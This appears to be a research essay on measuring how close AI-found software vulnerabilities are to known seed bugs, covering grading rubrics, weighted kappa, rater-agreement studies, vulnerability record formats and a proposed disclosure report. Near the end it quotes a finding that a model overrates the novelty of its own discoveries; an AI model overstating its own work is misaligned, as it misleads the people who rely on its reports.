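| Root cause | Does the same operation fail because the code didn't ensure the same condition? | Do different operations fail in the same overlooked situation? |
| Trigger path | Does the input take the same route through the program? | Does it enter through the same interface or file format? |
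| Ancestry | Are both bugs in the same project? | Do the projects have some inherited code in common? |
| Exploitation | Would the seed's exploit work with only a new trigger and new fixed values? | Would at least one later technique still work? |

Three pairs from earlier sections get these grades. A question mark means that the accounts cited earlier don't settle the answer.

| Pair | Location | Form | Root cause | Trigger path | Ancestry | Exploitation |
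|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JScript, CVE-2019-1367 and CVE-2020-0674 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GIMP and libXcursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | ? |
| Linux, Copy Fail and PinTheft | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The JScript pair is fairly easy to grade, since the triggers and exploits are nearly the same. The location grade is the least certain, because two faults in sorting a list could still be in separate functions.

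Judges should also be able to grade the GIMP pair consistently if they follow the wording about file formats. A judge who counted every malicious file as the same way in would give trigger path a 1 instead of a 2.

The Linux pair is hard to grade because Rice's account supports two answers about root cause. A judge who starts from the missing check on shared file pages, which Rice finds in the whole family, would say both bugs involve the same overlooked situation and give a 1, while one who starts from the particular fault in each bug would give a 2.

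Neither judge has misread the code. A rule could settle the grade. For example, if judges had to describe only what the smallest correct patch would change, the grade would probably be a 2. Such a rule would make the grades more consistent, but it wouldn't show that 2 had been the right grade.

### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of pairs to which two judges give the same grade. Some of those matches would happen by luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

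κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching grades, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges grade 20 pairs of bugs for root cause. Each cell in the table shows how many pairs received that combination of grades.

| | Judge B gives 0 | Judge B gives 1 | Judge B gives 2 | Total |
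|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A gives 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Judge A gives 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Judge A gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The judges agree on 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 pairs, so Pₒ is 0.70. To find Pₑ, we multiply the two judges' totals for each grade, add the results and divide by 20²:

Pₑ = (7 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 7 × 6) / 400 = 0.33

Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.55.

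Two graders can easily agree by chance because there are only three grades. Chance agreement would be rare in *VICBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities, where annotators had to identify the change that introduced each flaw from a median of 1,690 candidates.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is a poor fit for ordered grades. If one judge gives 0 and the other 1, the pair may simply be near the boundary, and both judges still think the bugs are fairly close. If one gives 0 and the other 2, one judge sees a repeat of a known mistake where the other sees an unrelated one. Weighted kappa gives the second disagreement a larger penalty:

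κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the penalty when judge A gives grade i and judge B gives grade j. Oᵢⱼ is the number of pairs given those grades, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is A's total for grade i times B's total for grade j, divided by 20. A simple penalty is the number of steps between the grades.

All six disagreements in the table are by one step, so the observed penalty is 6. By chance, we would expect 9.2 disagreements of one step and 4.2 of two steps, for a penalty of 9.2 + 2 × 4.2 = 17.6. Weighted kappa is 1 − 6/17.6, or 0.66.

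Suppose two other judges have the same totals and agree on 14 pairs, but four of their six disagreements are between a grade of 0 and a grade of 2. Their observed penalty is 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and their weighted kappa is only 0.43.

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all pairs have the same grade. Suppose two more judges each give 18 pairs a 2 and two pairs a 1, but no pair gets a 1 from both. They agree on 16 of the 20 pairs, more than either of the other teams, yet they never agree on which bugs are closer.

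| Judges | Same grade | Plain kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six disagreements, all one step apart | 14 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Six disagreements, four of them two steps apart | 14 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Nearly every grade is a 2 | 16 of 20 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Real collections can be far more uneven. In one test for *PROBE*, only 67 of 17,177 pairs of bug reports were matches. A judge who always answered "different" would be right 99.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

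Kappa can also look too low when one answer dominates. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), raters decided whether AI-written patches fixed the root cause of a bug or only its symptom. They agreed 81% of the time for one repair tool and 86% for another, but the kappas were 0.57 and 0.62. The paper attributes the low kappas to the large majority of root-cause fixes, which made chance agreement high. A study should publish the full table of grades so readers can see whether a low kappa comes from inconsistent raters or an uneven sample.

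Weighted kappa, like the weighted sum of grades, depends on an assumption about the size of the steps. If the penalty is the square of the number of steps, the first team's score rises from 0.66 to 0.77 and the second team's falls from 0.43 to 0.31. Researchers should choose the penalties before they see the grades.

### How well do people agree on similar questions?

Research on code clones comes closest to this task, because the judges compare two pieces of code. Kapser, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, asked experts at an international workshop whether candidate pairs were clones. Fewer than half of the candidates got the same answer from at least 80% of the judges. The experts appeared to differ mainly in their criteria, not in how they read the code. The study was small, and the judges had no shared definition of a clone, so a written rubric might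 have helped.

Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues (2015) had 18 people judge part of a standard collection of clones and found that a significant number of its accepted examples were debatable. Neither study covered vulnerabilities, but judging whether code is a clone resembles grading form, which ought to be one of the easier dimensions.

Agreement on root causes depends on who the judges are and whether researchers measure it before or after the judges discuss their answers. For *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024), two co-authors sorted 350 errors made by code-checking tools into categories of root cause. Their agreement (kappa) was around 0.5 in the first three rounds and reached 1.0 after they discussed each round. The 0.5 is a better guide to how well two strangers would agree using the same categories, because the 1.0 came after two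 colleagues had settled their differences.

*An Exploratory Characterization of Bugs in COVID-19 Software Projects* (2020) compared an additional rater's labels with those of its two authors. Kappa was 0.80 and 0.84 on whether an issue report described a bug, and 0.65 and 0.68 on the category of each of 250 bugs. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) also found poor agreement on the type of bug, with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, below 0.667. It notes that most disagreements in its coding came from people describing related things from different viewpoints, much like the two readings of PinTheft.

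People can disagree even on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a function is vulnerable. *VulValidate* (2026) compared two earlier studies in which people had labelled the same functions, and found a kappa of 0.55 between their labels. Many of these functions were impossible to judge from their own code alone, so a lack of evidence may explain part of the disagreement.

The weakness labels in public databases give a rougher indication. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an AI tool to read the code and patches for 15,556 vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database's CWE label exactly matched the tool's choice in 49.7% of cases. Another 31.4% of the labels were different but defensible, and the evidence contradicted 3.6%. The tool was right on only 85% of a hand-checked set, so some mismatches are its mistakes. Still,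 reasonable alternatives were far more common than clear errors, and judges who pick between reasonable alternatives will often disagree.

### Severity scores are a warning

The largest relevant experiment is about severity. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), as in the rubric, a judge answers a short list of questions, each with a few fixed answers. A formula then combines the CVSS answers into a score from 0 to 10.

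*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each participant rated four of eight cases from written descriptions. The table gives some of the results as Finn's coefficient, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Two of the cases are cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in a visitor's browser.

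| Question | Main answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an attack on Chrome come from? | Network about 70%, local about 30% | 0.33 |
| Where can an attack on Adobe Acrobat come from? | Local about 60%, network about 40% | 0.21 |
| Where can someone intercept a connection from? | Network about 60%, adjacent network nearly 30% | 0.75 |
| Does scripting through a malicious link need a victim's help? | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
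| Does scripting stored on a web page need a victim's help? | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? (five cases) | No about 60%, yes about 40% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

People split in similar proportions in the first and third rows, but the coefficients are very different. CVSS lists "adjacent network" next to "network" and "local" one step further away, so the measure counts the disagreement in the third row as small. Wunder and colleagues still consider those answers noticeably inconsistent. A weighted score can therefore be high even when there is real disagreement between neighbouring grades.

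Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original cases again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. The severity changed in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings, which is almost as often as participants disagreed with each other.

These results probably make CVSS look worse than it is overall, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had called difficult. Some of the causes also look fixable. About 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation, and those who consulted it while scoring did better. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, so recruiting senior judges may help less than writing clear instructions and making sure judges use them.

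Judges also need to see the same evidence. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, found organisations, including Microsoft, that gave different ratings to vulnerabilities they had described in identical words. Some of these differences could be correct, since a short description can omit ways in which two bugs differ, but a judge who sees only the description can't tell whether they are.

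### Models as judges of whether two bugs are the same

AI models do well at deciding whether two reports describe the same bug. *PROBE* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether resolving the root cause of either bug would also resolve the other. In each of five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed and wrongly matched at most one other pair. All its errors were on three pairs for which it is debatable whether one fix would resolve both bugs, so the model may have trouble with the same cases that people would.

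Other tests check whether an AI system's finding matches a known vulnerability. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security judged 50 findings without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the model agreed with them on 48. In *DREA* (2026), two security researchers received the same evidence as the model and judged the quality of its explanations. Their kappa with each other was 0.84, and their kappas with the model were 0.92 and 0.88.

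Grading is less consistent when the reference answer is vague. Zhu reports that human evaluators and a GPT-5 judge disagreed on 9 of 50 cases. The model accepted partial matches more readily when the CWE labels were broad, and some patches were so far from the fault that even people couldn't pinpoint the vulnerable code.

A perfect score can also come from an easy test. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* tested three model judges on 48 reports of ten known bugs, and they recognised every duplicate. But a judge that always answered "same" would also have scored 100%, and the paper acknowledges that the test did not include different bugs with similar crashes. The paper's human review of real reports is more informative. Reviewers reversed none of the judge's 27 decisions to merge reports in the main experiment, and seven of 70 in another.

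Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share mistakes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two of Anthropic's models, Opus and Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Human reviewers confirmed all 25 of the shared verdicts they sampled. Among 25 disagreements, the reviewers sided with Opus 21 times and with Sonnet four times.

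None of these tests asks a judge to grade how far apart two different bugs are, and their rules can give misleading results if used for that purpose. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tells its judge to record a mismatch if an explanation names a different cause or points to the wrong variable, function, path or check. This rule is sensible for checking whether a model has understood one particular bug, but it would count a variant with the same mistake in another function as a mismatch, although the variant's root-cause distance is zero.

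### A study that would settle the matter

A direct study would have several people independently grade the same pairs of bugs. Two bugs picked at random will usually be far apart on most dimensions, so researchers could draw roughly equal numbers of pairs from four sources: duplicates and failed patches, acknowledged variants, discovered bugs with a published seed, such as AFuzz's, and unrelated bugs with the same CWE label. The pairs should include different bugs with similar crashes, which the Windows test left out. The resulting kappa would apply to this balanced sample, not to a collection in which nearly every pair is far apart.

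Twenty pairs would be too few. A rough standard error for plain kappa is:

SE ≈ √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / n) / (1 − Pₑ)

For the first two judges in the worked example, this gives a 95% range of about 0.25 to 0.85, which covers weak to excellent agreement. With 200 pairs and the same rates, the range would be about 0.46 to 0.65. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of AI risks with recorded incidents. With only 17 items, its weighted kappa of 0.20 had a wide 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57.

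Every judge should grade every pair, as three annotators did with every item in *CheckerBench* (2026). At 15 minutes a pair, 200 pairs would take each judge 50 hours. That is a lot of time, but five judges would be enough to show whether one of them graded differently from the rest.

The judges should have had no part in finding the bugs or writing the rubric. For each bug, they would see the code before and after the fix, an input that triggers the fault, and a record of the steps the program takes to reach it. Grading exploitation would also require working exploits, so it might be possible only for some pairs. The researchers would remove CVE numbers, CWE labels, severity scores, the finder's name and any claim of novelty. Judges shouldn't know which bug was the seed or whether an AI system found the other one. They will still recognise some famous bugs, so they should flag those pairs,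 and the researchers can check whether the grades for them differ from the rest.

Before seeing the two bugs together, each judge would write one sentence describing each bug's root cause. If two judges wrote similar sentences but gave different grades, the rubric would need clearer criteria. If their sentences differed, the judges would need better evidence or a rule about how generally to describe a mistake. Kapser and colleagues' result suggests unclear criteria would cause more of the disagreement.

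The study should report agreement separately for each dimension, measured before the judges discuss their grades. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which studied AI-written code, reported separate figures for whether a case was a real failure and what kind of failure it was, although its main result was a combined kappa of 0.71. For bugs, near-perfect agreement on ancestry could hide poor agreement on root cause in a combined figure, and root cause is the result that matters most. Some judges should also regrade a sample several months later, as in the CVSS study.

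Model judges could then grade the same pairs from the same evidence. If a model's grades matched human grades about as closely as human graders matched each other, evaluators could use it on collections too large to grade by hand. The judges should include models from several developers, because a model may share blind spots with the system that found the bugs.

The researchers would need to set a minimum level of agreement in advance, such as 0.667 for root cause. If graders reached it, evaluators could publish single grades with some confidence. If graders agreed on 0 but often confused 1 and 2, evaluators could merge those two grades and report only whether the mistake was the same. If graders couldn't agree even on 0, a published root-cause grade would mostly reflect who did the grading.

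## Why is there no agreed scale?

Most organisations that handle vulnerabilities need to know whether two bugs are the same, which takes only a yes or no answer. Few have a reason to record how far apart two different bugs are, and some might be worse off if they did. Even if judges could apply a rubric consistently, someone would have to adopt it, vulnerability records would need a field for the grades, and outsiders would need enough evidence to check those grades.

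No standard or proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to grade the relation between two vulnerabilities, though some come close. *FAST* (Anderson, 2026) proposes ordered severity grades for bugs that AI agents find. Anderson derived the grades from one researcher's bug bounty reports and the companies' verdicts on them, leaving out duplicates because a duplicate shows only that someone else reported the bug earlier. Bounty programmes produce many severity verdicts to learn from, but their only routine verdict on similarity is "duplicate".

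*COMPASS* (2026) describes relations between several patches for one vulnerability. Its researchers inspected 1,050 database entries, then asked 20 experienced developers whether their categories would help people decide which patches to adopt. The resulting six types, which include "Mirror" and "Fixing-of-Fixing", have no order. Someone choosing patches needs to know whether one repairs another, and a measure of how similar they are would add little.

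### Conflicting uses of "variant"

One obvious name for a grade, "variant", already has several meanings. *SEEK* (2026) notes that CWE uses the word for its most specific level of weakness.

For Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, "variant" is part of a numbering system. Variants 1 and 2 are the original Spectre flaws and Variant 3 is Meltdown, each with its own CVE identifier. The numbers don't measure distance, and none of the three is a variant of an earlier seed.

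Elsewhere, "variant" means a similar bug, under the stricter and looser definitions compared earlier. Stone's table of 2020 attacks lists both the Windows printing bug and the arguable Chrome one in a single column headed "Variant of". Anyone who searched security databases for "variant" to collect near pairs would find entries using the word in all of these senses.

### What vulnerability records can express

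The standard CVE format has no field for related bugs. FreeBSD's record for CVE-2026-4747 contains the affected versions, a weakness category, a reference and a credit to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". To record the connection to the 2007 Kerberos flaw, someone who knew about it would have had to mention it in the description or add a link.

The CVE Program's rules call for enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, but don't require the record to name them. The issuer should explain how identifiers are related when this would clarify a decision, and may do so in the description or references, where notes such as "incomplete fix for" an earlier CVE appear. Such a note identifies the earlier bug and the kind of relation, but not whether the original mistake survived or the developer missed the same mistake elsewhere.

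An older decision tree from the CVE Program (2014) was even less specific. It used a single question to cover both bugs left by an incomplete fix and new vulnerabilities introduced by the fix, so the answer wouldn't separate a surviving mistake from a new one.

The OSV format, which many databases of open-source vulnerabilities use, has three fields for links. Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, define them as follows:

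- `aliases` lists other identifiers for the same vulnerability. A patch for one must fix the other and nothing else.
- `upstream` points from, for example, a Linux distribution's advisory to the original bug in a library that the distribution includes.
- `related` covers closely related vulnerabilities that fit neither of the other fields, including one that is "similar but completely different".

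The last field is the only one that could link a seed to a variant, but it is loosely defined. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) describes it as linking vulnerabilities with a common root cause or impact, so two bugs with different causes but the same impact would qualify.

Databases also differ in which vulnerabilities they treat as the same and which as only related. *data/reports*, a change to the Go programming language's vulnerability database, notes that osv.dev sometimes treats two identifiers as aliases when Go's maintainers consider them only related.

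Chang and Cox specify that `related` works in both directions but does not carry over: if A is related to B and B to C, A need not be related to C. A distance would usually tell us more, because most mathematical distances obey the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If A and B were 1 apart, and B and C were 1 apart, then A and C could be at most 2 apart. A `related` link has no size, so a chain of them puts no limit on the distance between its ends.

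Two newer formats have more kinds of link. GCVE (2026) recommends nine, including `equal`, `subset` and `overlap`. One of the nine, `possibly_related`, is for "a weak or uncertain association", the closest any of these formats comes to expressing degree. But it combines the strength of a link with how certain we are of it, and we can be certain that two bugs are only slightly alike, or unsure whether they are identical.

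Jacobs (2026), in *Vulnerability relationships in CNA and ADP containers*, a draft proposal for the CVE record format, distinguishes vulnerabilities that are possibly the same from those that are possibly related. Its six relationship types include both `possiblySameAs` and `possiblyRelatedTo`. It also rejects a "magical numeric confidence score", which would have measured certainty rather than distance.

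The draft's `relatedTo` can mean that two bugs have the same root cause, affect the same family of components, or belong to one coordinated disclosure, so the nearly identical MIT and FreeBSD bugs would get the same label as two quite different bugs that a vendor announced together. One precedent the draft cites is SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, which distinguishes exact, close and related matches. These look a little like grades, but the draft has no equivalent of "close".

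| Relation | CVE record | OSV | GCVE | Jacobs's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bug with two identifiers | Free text | `aliases` | `equal` | `sameAs` |
| Different bugs that people confuse | Free text | No specific field | `not equal` | `distinctFrom` |
| Different bugs with the same root cause | Free text | `related` | `related` | `relatedTo` |
| A suspected connection | Free text | No specific field | `possibly_related` | `possiblyRelatedTo` |
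| How close two different bugs are | No field | No field | No field | No field |

GCVE allows others to add types, so a graded link would be possible there. But people have discussed typed links for at least a decade without moving on to degrees. The CVE Program's *Re: CNA Rules Announcement* (2016), a mailing-list message, pointed to a format for such links from a working group at FIRST, an association of incident response teams, and GCVE's list comes from that format. In the CVE Editorial Board's *Re: Current and future CVE states* (2017), a participant wrote that "merged to", "duplicate of" and "split from" covered basically every case in several thousand CVEs. That may well be true for someone maintaining a catalogue, who must keep identifiers in order but can ignore whether two separate entries resemble each other.

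### Who would gain from a grade?

Vendors have to decide whether to issue one fix or several, and many also issue CVE identifiers for their own products. Under the CVE Program's rules, issuers can merge or split identifiers without grading how similar the bugs are. A vendor that calls a new bug a close variant may be admitting that its last patch was too narrow. Updating old records also takes work, which issuers are supposed to weigh against the value of the new information.

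Bounty programmes have to decide whether to pay for a close variant of a bug that has already been reported. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* limits rewards to the first actionable report of a bug that Google didn't already know about. Under this rule, a variant either counts as a duplicate and earns nothing, or counts as a separate bug and is eligible for a reward.

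Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's 2026 announcement that AI has made it significantly easier "to find variants of known problems". According to SecurityWeek, researchers pointed out that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous value, although Google expected its total payments to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. The published changes don't seem to reduce rewards for bugs that closely resemble earlier ones. The Android programme now gives priority to bugs that AI tools have trouble detecting, which is closer to paying for distance, but this measures how hard a bug is for the tools to find rather than how much it resembles an earlier one.

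Payments are also poor public evidence of novelty. The Next Web (2026) reports that Google paid $1,000 for a Chrome flaw that attackers were exploiting, and that Google didn't explain the amount. The reward could have reflected the quality of the report, an earlier report of the same bug, or something else.

Researchers want credit for finding something new, and saying that a bug closely resembles an old one makes the find look less original. Under the bounty and CVE rules above, they get nothing in return for saying so. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the credit field in CVE records to sort vulnerabilities by whether the vendor, another organisation or an individual found them. It could not sort them by distance in the same way, because the records have no field for distance.

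AI developers benefit from reporting large totals. Penligent, a security company, reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Only 97 were known to have patches, and 88 had a CVE or GitHub identifier. Grading distance would divide that total into smaller and probably less impressive ones. At 15 minutes each, one judge would also need about 400 hours to grade 1,596 pairs, after someone had found the nearest known bug for each vulnerability. There is no evidence that Anthropic left out grades to protect its headline figure, and the workload alone could explain their absence.

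Academic papers have similar incentives. Developers had acknowledged 11 of the zero-days that Dong and colleagues counted, and four had CVE identifiers. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* counts 248 unique reports among the 334 that seven models submitted, after removing failures and each model's own repeats. It also estimates the bounties the bugs would earn, which came to $68,000 for DeepSeek's 19 bugs and $57,500 for Grok's 25. That difference gave the researchers good reason to look beyond the count, but they looked at value instead of similarity to earlier bugs.

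*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that building a system around a known class of bug can make the system look stronger while narrowing what it can discover. A developer who wants to report many bugs may therefore benefit from choosing productive seeds and searching for close variants. This also helps defenders, but readers can't tell from the count how the developer found the bugs.

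### Evidence that outsiders don't have

Outsiders often can't grade a pair because one of the bug reports is still private. Google makes Chrome bug reports public automatically 14 weeks after developers fix the bug. If a variant is fixed ten weeks after its seed, its report stays private until 24 weeks after the seed's fix. Chrome's source code is mostly open, so a patch may reveal the mistake sooner, but the trigger path is harder to recover without the report.

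Even a public patch may lack an explanation. Stone describes a Firefox flaw, CVE-2020-6820, as a variant of a bug that Mozilla had found internally in November 2018. The same sequence of function calls leads to both bugs, and their uses of freed memory occur a few calls apart. Mozilla patched the earlier bug in December 2019 but didn't add a comment explaining the patch until early March 2020, about a month before it patched the variant. Stone identifies the earlier bug by Mozilla's internal number instead of a CVE identifier, so a search of CVE records might not have found it.

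Less information is available about closed-source software, so Stone compared the two Windows printing bugs using code that researchers had reconstructed from the compiled program. CVE records don't provide the missing detail. They must name an affected product, but the rules only recommend identifying the faulty component or function, and only as far as necessary to identify the bug.

Search logs would show which earlier bugs an AI system had read, but developers seldom publish them. A post from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, argues that reports of AI-assisted finds should include the prompt, model, supplied context, available tools and level of effort. But developers have a legitimate reason to withhold logs, which may describe other suspicious code that nobody has fixed yet.

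### Is a single scale worth having?

There is a good case against having a single scale. The 2016 message to the CVE board suggested that different uses of vulnerability data need different levels of abstraction. Any single score needs weights, and a vendor and an evaluator would choose different ones. A discoverer could also easily inflate a single published score by comparing the find with a distant seed and ignoring a closer known bug.

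An official scale might not produce agreement either, as CVSS shows. Zhang and colleagues showed examples of conflicting scores to the US National Vulnerability Database and six other organisations that issue identifiers. They sorted the explanations that several organisations gave independently into eight recurring causes. The CVSS special interest group still discusses inconsistent scoring, and a distance scale would need similar upkeep for far fewer users.

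For some purposes, another measure would be more useful. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that the economically relevant question is how much time, computation and engineering a system needs to reach the right part of the code without guidance. A company budgeting for searches would learn more from that amount than from a distance. But the amount changes with the model and the tools, and it could be small either because the mistake was familiar or because the system was very capable.

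These objections are mostly about combining everything into one number. Separate grades for root cause, location, exploitation and so on avoid the need to choose weights, and users can ignore the grades that don't matter to them. The grades could also fit into the existing proposals. Jacobs's draft includes an optional text field for the basis of a link, and its limit of 1,024 characters is enough for a few grades and the name of the rubric. Judges might still disagree about individual grades, and someone would have to assign them.

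Anyone who needs a single number could weight and add the published grades, but the grades can't be recovered from a published total. With equal weights, a total of 4 could mean the same mistake in an unrelated program (2 each for location and ancestry) or a completely different mistake in the same function (2 each for form and root cause).

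## What should an AI discovery claim say about distance?

A discovery claim should name the designated seed and the nearest known bug, and grade how far the new bug is from each. It should also describe the search in enough detail for an outsider to challenge the grades. Anthropic's public ledger covers thousands of bugs found by AI but has no field for either of these earlier bugs.

### What Anthropic's ledger records

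By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had patched 629 of them. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real, but that figure includes bugs someone else had already reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without this check, so some of those may be false alarms.

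Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields recorded for each find: project, title, bug class, code version, location, dates, severity ratings, description, technical details and steps to reproduce the bug. There is no field for a seed, a related earlier bug or what the model had to work with.

The record for CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD bug with a close relative in MIT Kerberos, follows this form. In the suggested fix, Anthropic mentions a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in FreeBSD. The free text can therefore describe a related bug, but readers would have to read every record to find such remarks.

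Some public entries look closely related. Two finds in Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, are both use-after-free bugs in a component called sharkd. Judging by their titles, the program in both cases keeps a reference to a temporary object that no longer exists, so they are probably near variants, but their entries don't link them. A find in LibreOffice came from storing a 32-bit number in 16 bits, much like the 2020 FreeType bug, and its entry lists no related bug.

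The bug class does little to show how far a discovered bug lies from its seed. Nearly half of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic listed have the class "out-of-bounds write", which describes the damage rather than its cause. According to their titles, the causes included a truncated number, a wrong counter variable and a limit set at twice the size of an array.

An entry doesn't always correspond to one bug. One FreeBSD entry has two CVE identifiers, and its title lists faults in two unrelated parts of the kernel. Three advisories each cover the same three finds in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program. A distance grade therefore has to apply to a single bug, because an entry or advisory may cover several.

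The ledger can mark identical bugs. "Duplicate" means that Anthropic had already recorded the same bug, and "withdrawn" includes finds that repeated an issue someone else already knew about. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the ledger since its launch in May 2026, counted two duplicates and 245 withdrawn finds about five months after Anthropic began the programme (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because it had discovered that many reported finds duplicated bugs it had already recorded. If identical bugs can go unnoticed for months, near variants will be harder to spot without a deliberate search.

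Garrity also found 18 revealed bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a similar case, an OpenSSL bug that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These cases don't prove that Claude copied a public fix, because finds wait in a long queue for human review and a maintainer may have patched the bug after Claude found it. A reader would need the date of the search, as well as the date of the report, to tell whether Claude found the bug before it was patched.

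### Novelty in system cards and risk thresholds

Developers also describe their models' hacking ability in system cards, which report the tests they ran before a release. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz.

None of the four scores measures how much a bug differs from earlier ones. The first three come from tests that use known bugs. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 that developers had already patched, according to Anthropic. In the Firefox test, models try to exploit flaws in version 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148. OSS-Fuzz is more open-ended, since models search about a thousand open-source repositories for crashes. But Anthropic grades the worst crash on five tiers of severity, and a model could reach the top tier with a copy of a well-known bug.

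Anthropic uses novelty in its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies the CB-1 threshold to non-novel weapons and CB-2 to novel ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updates the threshold for novel weapons.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. Since earlier Claude models had already found thousands of previously unreported bugs, "novel" presumably means something more, perhaps an unfamiliar kind of mistake or a new way to exploit one. Grading root cause and exploitation separately would let a developer state which it means. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos's abilities, likewise warns against conflating discovery with exploitation.

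### A minimal report

Seven items would cover most of what a reader needs to judge the distance.

| Item | What the developer would publish | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The prompt, code, tools and hints, and how people chose the target | An undisclosed hint |
| Log | The files, commits and web pages that the system opened | An undisclosed example that the system came across during the run |
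| Designated seed | Its identifier, or "none" | Presenting variant analysis as an open-ended search |
| Nearest known bug | Its identifier, the collection, the cut-off date and who searched | Making a find look original by comparing it only with a distant seed |
| Grades | One for each dimension, and the rubric | A vague phrase such as "loosely related" |
| Judge | Who gave the grades and what evidence they had | Undisclosed self-grading |
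| Runs without the seed | Successes and attempts, with and without it | An untested assumption about how much the seed helped |

Developers already publish some of this. Axios reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had no specific instructions when it found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, told Fortune (2026) that the model chose its own methods. This suggests that the prompt contained no seed. But Claude found the Ghostscript bug, one of the 500, by working from an example in the project's history, and readers would need a log to tell how many of the others began that way.

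A complete log still wouldn't rule out that the model relied on memory from training, but an evaluator can make this less likely by choosing an earlier bug that became public after the model's training data ended.

Naming the seed is easy, and Park and Yun did it for every AFuzz find. If a system had several seeds, the claim should report the distance from the found bug to the closest one. Otherwise a team could supply 50 seeds and report the distance to the least similar one.

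The judge should not be the model that found the bug. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrates minor variations on existing work. That finding comes from biology and may not carry over to software, but it is a good reason to check a model's view of its own discoveries before trusting it.

The last item needs repeated runs. If a system finds a bug with probability p in each independent run, then

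probability of missing it in all n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

AFuzz rediscovered its own bugs from their seeds in about 30% of runs. If another system had the same success rate with a seed, and the seed made no difference, a single run without it would still fail 70% of the time. Nine runs without the seed would all fail only about 4% of the time, so nine runs is a more sensible minimum than one. If the search had no designated seed, the evaluator can instead remove the nearest known bug from the system's environment, for example by deleting the project's commit history.

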